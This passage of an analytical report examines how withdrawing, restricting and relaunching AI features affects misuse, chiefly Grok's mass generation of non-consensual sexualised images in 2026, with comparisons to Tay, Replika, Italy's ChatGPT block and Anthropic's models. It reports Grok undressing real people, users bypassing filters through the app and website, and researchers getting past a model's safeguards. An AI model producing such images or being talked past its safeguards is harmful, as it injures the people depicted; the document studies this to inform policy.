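An independent count suggests that Conger and colleagues' estimate is on the right scale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with the 200,000 a day their estimate implies.

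*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), written for AI Forensics, covered a slightly earlier period. Of 20,000 images that the @Grok account made from 25 December to 1 January, 53% showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. This period includes the day of Musk's posts and the day after, so the figure is not a baseline from before the posts. Output was growing so quickly that a large part of the sample may come from those two days.

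### The paywall and the filter

On 8–9 January, X restricted the @Grok account's image functions to paying subscribers, ending the free daily allowance for other users. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still generated images for non-subscribers. Quartz reported that non-subscribers could also still edit images on X itself.

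Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they do not say by how much. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78%.

On 14 January X announced a worldwide filter to stop the @Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would block certain kinds of generated image in countries where they were illegal, according to FEU Advocate's *PH restores Grok access after ban over AI-generated sexual content*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikini pictures of women but still granted some milder ones.

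AI Forensics reported that the share of the @Grok account's images showing people in minimal attire fell from 53% before the restrictions to less than 10% by 13–14 January. This is the best evidence that the restrictions worked, because it is the only measure that a single organisation reported for both before and after them.

It is hard to say which restriction was responsible, because AI Forensics took its second measurement just as X was announcing the filter. xAI may have switched the filter on before the announcement, as AI Forensics' reference to new safeguards implies. Public anger may also have discouraged users, or the novelty may have worn off.

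The paywall alone could explain the fall only if subscribers had behaved very differently from other users. Before the change, about 10% of subscribers' images would have had to show minimal attire, compared with 65% of other users'. A gap that large is possible but unlikely, so a change in what the tool would produce probably explains part of the fall.

In the first week, there was no sign on X that the paywall had raised the misuse rate by driving out casual users. But the filter may have hidden such an effect by refusing requests from people who had paid to misuse the tool.

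### Blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Three governments blocked Grok altogether. LexisNexis dates Indonesia's block to 10 January and Malaysia's to 11 January, while AI Forensics gives 12 January for both. The Philippines followed on 16 January.

| Country | Block lifted | What the authorities relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 21 January | A technical assessment, and a promise to remove image-manipulation tools |
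| Malaysia | 23 January | A meeting with X, which confirmed that it had put safeguards in place |
| Indonesia | 1 February | A letter promising stronger safeguards and limits on some features |

The Philippine cybercrime centre quoted the company as promising that its platform would "no longer use any content manipulation" (The Star, *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes*, 2026). Several agencies had carried out the technical assessment together (Newsbytes.PH, *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments*, 2026). Malaysia's regulator lifted its block two days after meeting X (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). Indonesia made the most explicit threat, with Antara News quoting an official who said the ministry would keep checking the promised measures and could reimpose the ban.

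Grok's behaviour in the rest of the world did not match the company's promises. The OECD's incident record *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) reports that in early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people without their consent. Reuters' test doesn't show whether the same requests would have worked in Manila or Jakarta.

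These blocks are the closest the Grok case comes to a withdrawal and relaunch, because the whole tool became unavailable and then returned with changes. But no one has published misuse figures for the three countries before, during and after the blocks. The Quint reported that Indonesians easily bypassed their country's block with software that hides a user's location.

xAI could still learn something from its own records. The filter of 14 January applied everywhere, so the company could compare requests from Indonesia after 1 February with requests from similar countries that never blocked Grok. If misuse was lower in Indonesia, the block might have had a lasting effect beyond that of the filter.

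### Grok's app and website

X announced a worldwide filter that covered the @Grok account but not Grok's own app and website. On 19 January AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The material made on the app and website was far more explicit than the pictures on X, and some of it appeared to show minors. Desmarais reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that users could bypass X's restrictions by going directly to the website.

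These 2,000 conversations can't establish a misuse rate for the app and website, because outsiders can see results there only when a user shares a link, and people who share links may make unusual pictures. xAI also allowed adult images of imaginary people, so nudity alone did not break its rules.

Protection also depended on who was in the photograph. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter from The Verge, who uploaded pictures of himself. Grok removed his clothes for free on the app, on the website and in the chat inside X.

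Some misuse may have moved from the public account to these private routes. Such displacement within one company's products would look like a success in a study of public posts on X. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes people had made on the app and website. X could say only that it had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada.

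The restrictions may have helped even if many misusers found other ways to make the pictures, because private pictures usually do less harm and give other users nothing to copy.

### Repeat requesters in February and March

In the weeks after the restrictions, from 19 February to 27 March, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou collected about 2 million public conversations with the @Grok account for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026). They repeatedly retrieved the newest replies at random times of day to approximate a random sample. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041 of those.

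An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of all the conversations examined. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%. On most days the share was in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%.

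X may have removed some of the images in the 1,436 missing conversations for breaking its rules. If all of those conversations had been abusive, the rate would have been 5.8%. The study also left out requests that produced no image, so it can't be used to estimate how often the filter blocked abusive requests.

A small group was responsible for most of the abuse. Of the 19,998 people who asked for images, 839 had at least one confirmed case. Among them, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 857 of the 1,526 cases, or 56.2%. The nine most active people accounted for 309 cases, about a fifth of the total.

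Abusive requests were probably more concentrated among repeat requesters than these figures show. Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample of conversations, so some people who appear once had made other abusive requests that the sample missed. The results suggest that action against repeat requesters could remove much of the visible misuse on X, though 669 people with one recorded case each accounted for 43.8% of recorded cases.

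Most cases involved a single target, and 80.9% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The software classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the software agreed with human judgements of people's public roles only 52% of the time.

Images had also become a much smaller part of what people did with the public account. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of posts mentioning @Grok in late December asked for an image. In February and March, Grok produced an image in 2.5% of conversations. The first figure measures requests and the second measures finished images, so the tenfold gap exaggerates the change, but it is consistent with a large fall in volume after the paywall.

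### Findings in June and the lawsuits

Later reports found less misuse on X but did not show that it had ended. In April, NBC News found dozens of sexualised images that users had posted publicly on X over the previous month, according to NewsX.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes an investigation WIRED published in June. WIRED looked through hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including celebrities and a politician. The company removed the material after WIRED asked about it. Researchers told WIRED that the filters introduced since January seemed to have reduced "undressing" images of real people. Fewer such images were appearing on X, and users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter rules.

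These complaints suggest that the filters hindered some users, but they don't show whether those users gave up, kept trying or moved to another company's tool. WIRED's examples show that serious failures continued, but not how common they were.

On 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had introduced several layers of safeguards but had not shown that they worked. JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026) reported that the commissioner recommended that X suspend the function until it had comprehensive protection in place. The companies rejected the findings, and the commissioner could not force them to comply.

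In January, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of her. On 16 January, California's attorney general sent a letter demanding that the company stop the creation and distribution of such material (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). A group of attorneys general also asked the company to remove existing images, act against the users responsible and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. A class action followed in California in March. In May, SpaceX, which had become xAI's parent company, told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok.

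Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their state consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes Virginia's allegations. The state alleges that the companies tried to attract users to a lagging product by leaving out safeguards that most major AI developers use. It says that the paywall "simply made that generation profitable" and that X misled the public in January about its restrictions, because users could still make sexualized images on the app and website. It also accuses the companies of responding too slowly when users openly shared ways to get around the filters.

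Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent non-consensual sexualised images (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*).

The company replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it closes accounts and informs the police where appropriate. No court has ruled on the allegations. Both lawsuits rely heavily on earlier journalism, so they add little independent evidence about how common misuse was. They could add more if the courts order the companies to hand over their records.

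### Why the figures do not form one curve

It is tempting to put the percentages in order of date and conclude that misuse fell from 65% to 3%. But the researchers counted different things:

| Source | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images showing people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
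| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images showing people in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got one | 2.94–3.05% |

A picture of an invented woman in a bikini would count in every row except the last. Both the Center and Fontana and colleagues could count a picture that put a real, fully clothed person in a sexual pose, but it would not count as minimal attire. The last row also counts conversations, each of which can contain several images.

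The estimates also differed in how much people checked the software's results. In Fontana and colleagues' study, a reviewer rejected 42% of the conversations that the software had flagged. Without that review, the reported rate would have been 5.3% instead of 3.05%. The January estimates relied mainly on software, and people checked only some of the images.

Fontana and colleagues say they have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether misuse rose or fell. But the two AI Forensics measurements support a large fall in revealing images from the public account by mid-January. The later 3% figure shows that misuse continued, but not how much further it fell, if at all.

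The percentages don't show how much misuse occurred in February and March. Fontana and colleagues confirmed about 41 cases a day, but they don't know what fraction of all conversations they collected, so the true number could be many times higher. It would have to be thousands of times higher to match January's 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

### Copying, promotion or an easier tool

The January surge looks like a norm cascade, but several other causes were present at the same time.

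Users could not have made the pictures with Grok if it had refused their requests. Ease of use also mattered. Fontana and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to make and spread such an image once had to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture and post it elsewhere. Users of the @Grok account could do all of this in a single public reply. Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepfakes, a specialist site, hosted about 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take more work to make than pictures, but the gap between that total and Grok's suggests that Grok reached many people who had never looked for such a site.

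Ease of use can't explain the timing by itself, because the @Grok account had been able to edit photographs for about eight months and the new button appeared a week before the surge. Musk's posts fit the date better. Musk, a celebrity who also owned the platform, had shown millions of people what the tool could do and treated it as a joke.

However, the 14-fold increase is not an estimate of Musk's influence, because it compares total images before and after one date with no comparison group. Use was also already accelerating. The Center's total of 4.6 million images covers two more days, 29 and 30 December, than Conger and colleagues' total of 4.4 million. If both counted the same way, Grok made between 100,000 and 200,000 images on those two days, at least a third of the 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts.

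News coverage may have kept the surge going. X's head of product said on 6 January that the site had just recorded its highest engagement ever, although he did not mention the images. Some of that traffic probably came from people who had read about the scandal. The Quint reports that X pays some subscribers according to the attention their posts receive, which gave them a reason to post shocking pictures whether or not others did.

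There are also good reasons to suspect that users copied one another. Bouchaud found that 95% of posts mentioning @Grok were replies, almost always to someone else's post. An abusive request and its result therefore appeared directly below the photograph, where the next visitor could see both and repeat the request. Similarly, people in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues wrote more abusive comments when they saw abuse just above. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) describes the trend spreading from pictures of celebrities to those of ordinary people. The Quint found that users also taught one another on Reddit and Discord, so some people may have learnt methods as well as norms.

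On balance, a permissive tool made the surge possible, and Musk's posts and the news coverage probably explain much of its speed. Copying very likely contributed too, but nobody has measured how much. By February and March, though, a small group of persistent users was behind most cases. That fits determined misusers better than a trend still drawing in newcomers, but the paywall had also removed many casual users who might have joined in.

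X could use its own records to check whether seeing abusive replies made people more likely to make a first abusive request. In late 2025, Fontana and colleagues asked X for access to data on Grok under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but the company declined.

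## Do other withdrawn and restored AI features fit the predictions?

The Grok figures come from one scandal on one platform. Other AI features have also been withdrawn and restored, so their users' behaviour can be compared with the predictions from the studies of streets, forums and reopened services.

### Four predictions

*Misuse should fall where people lose access to the feature.* After Reddit's bans, members who stayed on the site used fewer slurs there, and police seizures of attack services reduced attacks for about six weeks. For an AI tool, the prediction is partly true by definition, because nobody can misuse a feature that is switched off. A test would therefore have to count what the same people do with other tools while it is off.

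*Committed users should move elsewhere or wait.* Parler's users visited other fringe networks during its closure, and half of Kiwi Farms' core members stayed through repeated outages. But the most active members of the subreddits banned in 2020 cut back their commenting more than other members did.

*Newcomers should be easier to deter than existing users.* Reddit's quarantines sharply reduced the number of newcomers posting, but the language in the subreddits hardly changed.

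*Misuse should return faster if old examples remain visible.* This prediction has the weakest support. It is inferred from findings that people write more abuse directly below other abuse and that removing hostile comments makes later comments milder. None of the studies of reopened services compared relaunches with and without old examples visible.

### Where the comparison with forums may fail

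Withdrawing an AI feature takes away a tool but, unlike banning a subreddit, leaves its users a place to meet. People who lose an image editor can look for a replacement together. Withdrawing a tool may therefore stop more misuse at first than a ban would, but lead to more displacement later.

An AI provider can also refuse each request, whereas moderators usually remove a post after someone has published it. But a refusal costs the user little, and they can try again. Suppose a filter stops 90% of abusive requests and every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

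1 − 0.9ⁿ

If a filter lets through 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance. The filter would stop most curious newcomers but far fewer persistent users. The real gap between the two groups is probably smaller, because a filter that blocks one request will tend to block similar ones, and a provider can close accounts that keep trying.

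Banning a subreddit removes thousands of examples that people could have copied, but withdrawing an image tool may remove few because many AI outputs are private. Deleting old examples should therefore matter mainly for features with a public feed, and even then the company can't delete copies that people have posted on other sites.

Some substitutes, such as open-weight models, can't be withdrawn, because their developers publish the files needed to run them and anyone who has downloaded those files can keep using them. Unlike people rebuilding a forum, someone with their own copy of a model doesn't need others to join them. Running a model takes some skill and a suitable computer, so open-weight models should be more useful to committed misusers than to newcomers, unless a commercial service runs the model for them.

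Finally, the tool may have changed by the time it returns. Suppose that before a withdrawal people make 1,000 abusive requests a week and 10% succeed, producing 100 abusive pictures. After the relaunch they make only 800 requests a week, but a more capable model fulfils 25% of them, producing 200 pictures. The number of abusive pictures has then doubled even though the withdrawal reduced people's attempts.

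### Reasons for withdrawal

The predictions are about misuse, so the best tests are features that companies withdrew because users misused them. Several well-known withdrawals had other causes:

| Feature | Main reason for withdrawal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay, March 2016 | Users' misuse | A brief, accidental return a week later |
| Erotic role-play in the companion app Replika, February 2023 | Regulator's order | A return in March for earlier users only |
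| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | Regulator's order | A return in late April |
| Images of people in Google's Gemini, February 2024 | The system's faults | A return from August with a new image model |
| Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in OpenAI's Sora, October 2025 | Users' misuse | A way for other estates to request similar blocks |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Government order | A return with new safeguards |

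Microsoft switched Tay off within a day of launching it on Twitter, after users got it to post racist messages. When it came back by accident, it posted about taking drugs and sent people the same message over and over, and Microsoft took it offline again. So the trouble on its return came largely from the system. Tay also suggests that misuse might spread through the AI itself, a route that forums don't have. Microsoft had designed the chatbot to learn from conversations, so one person's abuse could in principle change what it wrote to others, even if they had never seen any abuse. It is unclear how much of its abuse Tay learned this way, because users got it to repeat some of the messages word for word.

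Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people because it produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi period. People who asked for a picture of a soldier were not misusing the tool, but Google still used the relaunch to guard against misuse. It started with paying users and did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people. Comparing misuse before and after the relaunch would therefore mix the effects of a new model, stricter rules and a different group of users.

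Sora's restriction was much narrower than a forum ban. The video app required permission to use a living person's likeness but allowed historical figures. OpenAI blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s likeness after users made disrespectful videos of him and his estate objected. The users, the tool and the audience all remained, so the easiest displacement would have been to videos of another dead celebrity in the same app.

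Meta's Instagram tagging function doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because critics objected to it before anyone had counted misuse. The behaviour Veiga documents is defensive. Within days of launch, people were posting instructions for keeping an account out of the tool's reach, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Researchers measured user behaviour in Italy more closely than in most of these cases. They studied ordinary use, since the data protection authority had acted over privacy, but the results are relevant to whether people who lose an AI tool give it up, replace it or get round the block.

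The apparent drop in software releases at the start of the block has not held up. In their 2023 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups of programmers, and the drop was the only statistically significant result of the eight. Even if a block had no effect, eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 34% of the time.

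Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which did not repeat the claim. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They used difference-in-differences to compare four working days before the block with four after it began. Overall, the block had no significant effect on how much programmers in Italy produced or on how often projects accepted their code, but they resolved fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs and other tasks. The chance that a programmer closed an issue on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4%.

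Less experienced programmers, defined as those with accounts created in 2017 or later, became more productive. They were roughly 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days, though the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that these programmers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were less able to spot.

The block may have had no overall effect because programmers got round it or switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that remained available. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives, but at the time Google offered Bard only in the United States and Britain. Or ChatGPT, then four months old, may not yet have made much difference to most people's work. The study had no data on who used ChatGPT, so it can't show which of these explanations is right.

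Experienced programmers may also have seemed unaffected because they were better at bypassing the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky doubt this because experienced programmers closed fewer issues too, which suggests that the block affected them. That decline is only weakly significant, but a separate comparison of people working on the same projects also showed some loss of output among experienced programmers. Skill may still have helped some of them keep their access, and if so, a country block on an image tool would hold back casual misusers more than technically skilled ones.

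### Getting round the block, and what happened afterwards

People who evade a block make it look less effective than it is for those who obey it. *Beyond Code*, a 2025 study of software development that also used the Italian block, makes this point about its own estimates. If a share *c* of users get round a block and carry on as before, then:

average effect = (1 − *c*) × effect on people who lose access

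Suppose a block reduces misuse by 80% among people who lose access, and a quarter of users evade it. If everyone had misused the tool equally, total misuse would fall by 60%. But if the evaders had been responsible for half of the misuse, it would fall by only 40%. Estimating a block's effect therefore requires knowing the evaders' share of misuse as well as how many there are.

*Beyond Code* (2025) reports that searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), a common kind of circumvention software, rose during the block and returned to their earlier level once Italy lifted it. Searches can fall while people keep using VPNs, because someone who has installed one has little reason to search for one again. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the extra searches faded within the first week, with the block still in place, while use of the harder-to-block version of the anonymity tool Tor stayed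 above its expected level all week. Searches are therefore a poor guide to whether people kept the software, and the gateway effect depends on whether they did.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that many employers forbid such software on work computers, so the block may have been harder to evade in an office than at home. Someone who wants to make abusive pictures will usually use their own device. Evasion could therefore be more common among misusers than among programmers at work.

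The 2024 study doesn't measure how quickly people came back to ChatGPT, because its data on programmers end on 6 April, about three weeks before OpenAI satisfied the authority and restored access.

### Replika's removal and return of erotic role-play

Replika is an app in which users talk to an AI companion, often as a friend or romantic partner. Subscribers could also use it for erotic role-play. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. In response, the company tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide. When users tried to start it, their companions answered "let's change the subject".

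Adults who had used this feature were not misusing it, since the company had sold it to them. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examines app-store reviews by other users, who objected to sexual advances from their AI companions. Some of them had come to the app for emotional support. The company removed the feature in response to a regulator, but the removal also addressed a fault that some users had wanted fixed.

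De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts from Reddit communities about Replika in January and February 2023. Their totals imply that posts rose from about 93 a day before the removal to about 374 a day afterwards. Negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. To allow for seasonal changes, they made the same comparison for early 2022. The negative share of posts rose by 12 percentage points more in 2023 than in 2022, and stayed high for nearly a month.

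Committed users protested, and on 24 March the company let people who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. *Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive later acknowledged that users' companions had changed after the February update. One would not expect this outcome from studies of forum bans, because Reddit had little to gain by restoring a racist subreddit. An AI company has more reason to restore a feature that its paying customers want back, and some of those customers may be misusers.

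Some users considered leaving. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about relationships with AI, sorts 137 posts into a topic that covers both missing features and moves between apps. The posts came from ten communities, including some devoted to Replika's rivals Nomi and Paradot. Because the topic combines complaints with moves, the number doesn't measure how many people left or indicate whether they came back in March.

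Replika's users also had more reason to wait than users of most AI tools. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 of them to rate, out of 100, how much they would mourn losing various things. The average was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. These users came from Replika's official online communities and were probably more attached than average, but the result helps explain why a rival app would be a poor substitute. Misusers of an image tool can find a substitute more easily, so they should move sooner.

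People who had joined on 30 or 31 January could get erotic role-play back, but those who joined on 1 or 2 February could not. The two groups were probably much alike, so the company could compare them in its records to see whether restoring the feature brought people back to the app or whether they would have returned anyway. De Freitas and colleagues' Reddit data can't be used to test this because they don't cover the weeks around the feature's return.

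### Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026

The most prominent return of withdrawn AI models in the second half of 2026 followed an order from the American government. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic said the order forced it to take both models down for everyone.

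The order came after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let it discover software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The finding is evidence that misuse was possible, but it doesn't measure how often users had misused the model.

In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 returned to the general public on 1 July. MeriTalk reported that global access to both models returned then, but AP's more detailed report said that Mythos 5 was still limited to government-approved American organisations.

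*Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reports that Fable 5 also returned with new usage limits and a new classifier, a program that screens for dangerous use. The classifier may also block harmless requests. A drop in misuse after 1 July could therefore mean that the classifier stopped dangerous requests, that the limits reduced use of every kind, or that users changed their behaviour.

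This case would be a weak test of whether committed misusers wait for a relaunch, even with full records. The models had been public for only a few days, so few people had time to build habits or a community around misusing them. People also had fewer comparable tools to switch to than usual, because OpenAI was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the government, according to AP. When several companies restrict their strongest models at once, users are more likely to fall back on older or open-weight models.

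### The predictions against the evidence

The Italian and Replika studies offer the most direct evidence on users' behaviour in these cases, but they cover little of what the predictions say:

| Prediction | ChatGPT in Italy (Kreitmeir and Raschky; *Beyond Code*) | Replika (De Freitas and colleagues; *Technically Love*) |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse falls where people lose access | Not measured | Not measured |
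| Committed users move or wait | Partly supported: searches for circumvention software and use of Tor rose | Partly supported: users protested and discussed other apps, but the number who moved was not measured |
| Newcomers are easier to deter than existing users | Not measured: the study compared programmers by experience, not by how long they had used ChatGPT | Not measured: the company itself excluded newcomers from the return |
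| Misuse returns faster if old examples remain visible | Not measured | Not measured |

Only the prediction about committed users has any support, and that evidence comes from people who had done nothing wrong. They could complain under their usual names, ask strangers for help and openly recommend another app. Misusers may find it harder to organise, especially if they fear punishment. But they also have less reason to return to a provider that has started watching for them, so they may be more likely to switch to another app than to wait for the feature to return.

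Grok remains the best available AI case for the other three predictions. The fall in revealing images from its public account fits the first, although some users may have moved to Grok's app and website. Later abuse was concentrated among repeat requesters, as one would expect if casual users are easier to deter, but the Grok studies did not separate newcomers from people who had misused the tool in January. They also did not compare places where old pictures remained visible with places where X had removed them.

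## Which ways of withdrawing and relaunching does the evidence favour?

No provider has published a comparison of different ways to withdraw an AI feature or to bring one back, so any ranking has to combine different kinds of evidence. In the table below, "AI" means that someone measured the effect, or something close to it, on an AI tool. "Forum" means studies of online communities and of other services that shut down or that suspended users. "Theory" means models and reasoning that nobody has tested in either setting.

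| Decision | What the evidence favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filter or full removal | A filter if it works, full removal until it does | AI for filters, theory for removal |
| Paywall | Only as an addition to a filter | AI |
| Country block | Only where the law requires it | AI, on evasion but not misuse |
| Routes to the tool | Secure all of the company's own routes on the same day | AI |
| Old outputs | Remove them from view but keep the records | Forum |
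| Length of absence | As long as the repair takes | Forum |
| Condition on return | Repaired, and tested before the announcement | Forum, with some AI |
| First users | A random sample of those who want access | Theory |
| Visibility of outputs | Private unless the user shares them | Forum for copying, theory for AI |
| Rules | Specific rules, shown where the user types | Forum |
| Repeat offenders | Stop them after the first confirmed case | AI for who offends, theory for the effect |

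### The deployment corrections framework

The most detailed plan for restricting a model after release comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. They divide the possible corrections into five kinds, each of which has a rough counterpart in recent cases:

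| Correction | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Restrict certain users or groups | Grok's paywall, OpenAI's block on users in Italy |
| Limit how often people can use the model | The usage limits on Claude Fable 5 |
| Restrict a capability or feature | X's filter on pictures of real people |
| Forbid certain uses and penalise breaches | Rules against faked intimate images, backed by suspension |
| Shut the model down | Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay |

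The plan from O'Brien and colleagues has four stages. First, the company lists the threats, decides what will trigger a correction and who may order it, and arranges substitutes for customers who depend on the model. Second, it monitors use. Third, when a trigger occurs, it contains the harm and repairs the cause. Fourth, it tests the repair, restores service and reviews what went wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown. If users copy what they see, the low threshold also lets a company take mild measures while there is still little to copy.

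The framework gives the least detail on relaunches. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar", including tests by outsiders, before a company restores a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. But they list the requirements for restoring a withdrawn model or feature among their open questions. They describe a useful precedent from vaccine trials. When a volunteer falls ill, the company can pause the trial, and an independent board then recommends restarting it, keeping it stopped, or restarting slowly with more testing.

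The framework addresses disasters that might kill millions, and covers only models whose developers control access. Its recovery stage therefore has no step for removing old outputs that others could imitate, or for dealing with users who have learnt how to misuse the model.

Later work has mostly extended the list of procedures. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats corrections as one layer of defence among several. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an NVIDIA policy that provides for rolling back or discontinuing a model if serious misuse emerges. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular drills, and reviews that avoid blame so that staff will be honest about mistakes. Cloud companies have been slower to write such procedures down. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that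 four of them document only part of how they would limit, suspend or shut down access.

It is unclear whether any of these measures work. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, used AI software to classify the responses reported in news articles about AI incidents, starting from 9,705 database entries. They added kinds of response that were missing from an existing list, including feature restrictions, court action and denial, and these additions made up 37–42% of the labels in each database. They stress that a reported restriction may not have reduced harm, and that the company may never have carried it out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for standard instructions on when to revoke access or roll back a model, and for studies and exercises to test them before companies adopt them widely.

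The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a British non-profit organisation, offered more specific advice while the Grok scandal was still going on. CIR's *Grok’d* draws five lessons:

1. Block the phrases that recur in abusive requests.
2. Use account and payment records to hold offenders to account.
3. Put safeguards on every route to the tool.
4. Find and close new workarounds quickly.
5. Treat the sexual manipulation of people's pictures as abuse, so that the law can reach it.

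CIR based these lessons partly on 1,625 requests made on X in one hour on 7 January 2026. It found the requests by keyword search, so they are not a random sample of what people asked Grok to do.

### Removal, paywall, country block or filter

Full removal stops new examples from appearing, but it also takes the tool away from many legitimate users. In the February and March sample that Fontana and colleagues collected, about 23 other people would have lost access for each known misuser.

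If withdrawing a model fails, it will probably be because misusers move to other tools, and how easily they can do that depends on the tools available. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which Reuters reporters tried to get sexualised pictures of one another from Grok. They sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. Someone who lost access to Grok would have needed to find a specialist tool or learn to get round another chatbot's safeguards, as some Reddit users had with Gemini, and many casual misusers would probably not have bothered.

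Fortune (2026) noted that Grok's paywall shut out the vast majority of users, so legitimate users lost nearly as much as they would have under full removal. The best evidence of the paywall's effect is AI Forensics' finding that non-subscribers had made 78% of the public account's images.

The dispute over paywalls concerns the users who pay. CIR argues that billing details make offenders easier to trace and hinder banned users from opening new accounts, though it adds that some people can pay in cryptocurrency. Refuge, a British charity that supports victims of domestic abuse, called the paywall "the monetisation of abuse". It accepted that payment might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and help trace offenders, but said this was little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in conviction.

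The later data support Refuge on the main point. Fontana and colleagues collected their sample after the paywall, when the public account made images only for subscribers, and 170 people still had two or more confirmed cases each within about five weeks. The sample does not show whether X later suspended them. But being traceable did not stop them from trying again, so a provider that relies on a paywall needs to use the records the paywall creates.

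Country blocks are the weakest option for a provider to choose. They take the tool away from everyone in the country who obeys the block, and people in Italy and Indonesia looked for ways around theirs. Nobody has measured how these blocks affect misuse. Their main value may be as a threat, since the companies behind Grok made promises to three governments that had blocked it.

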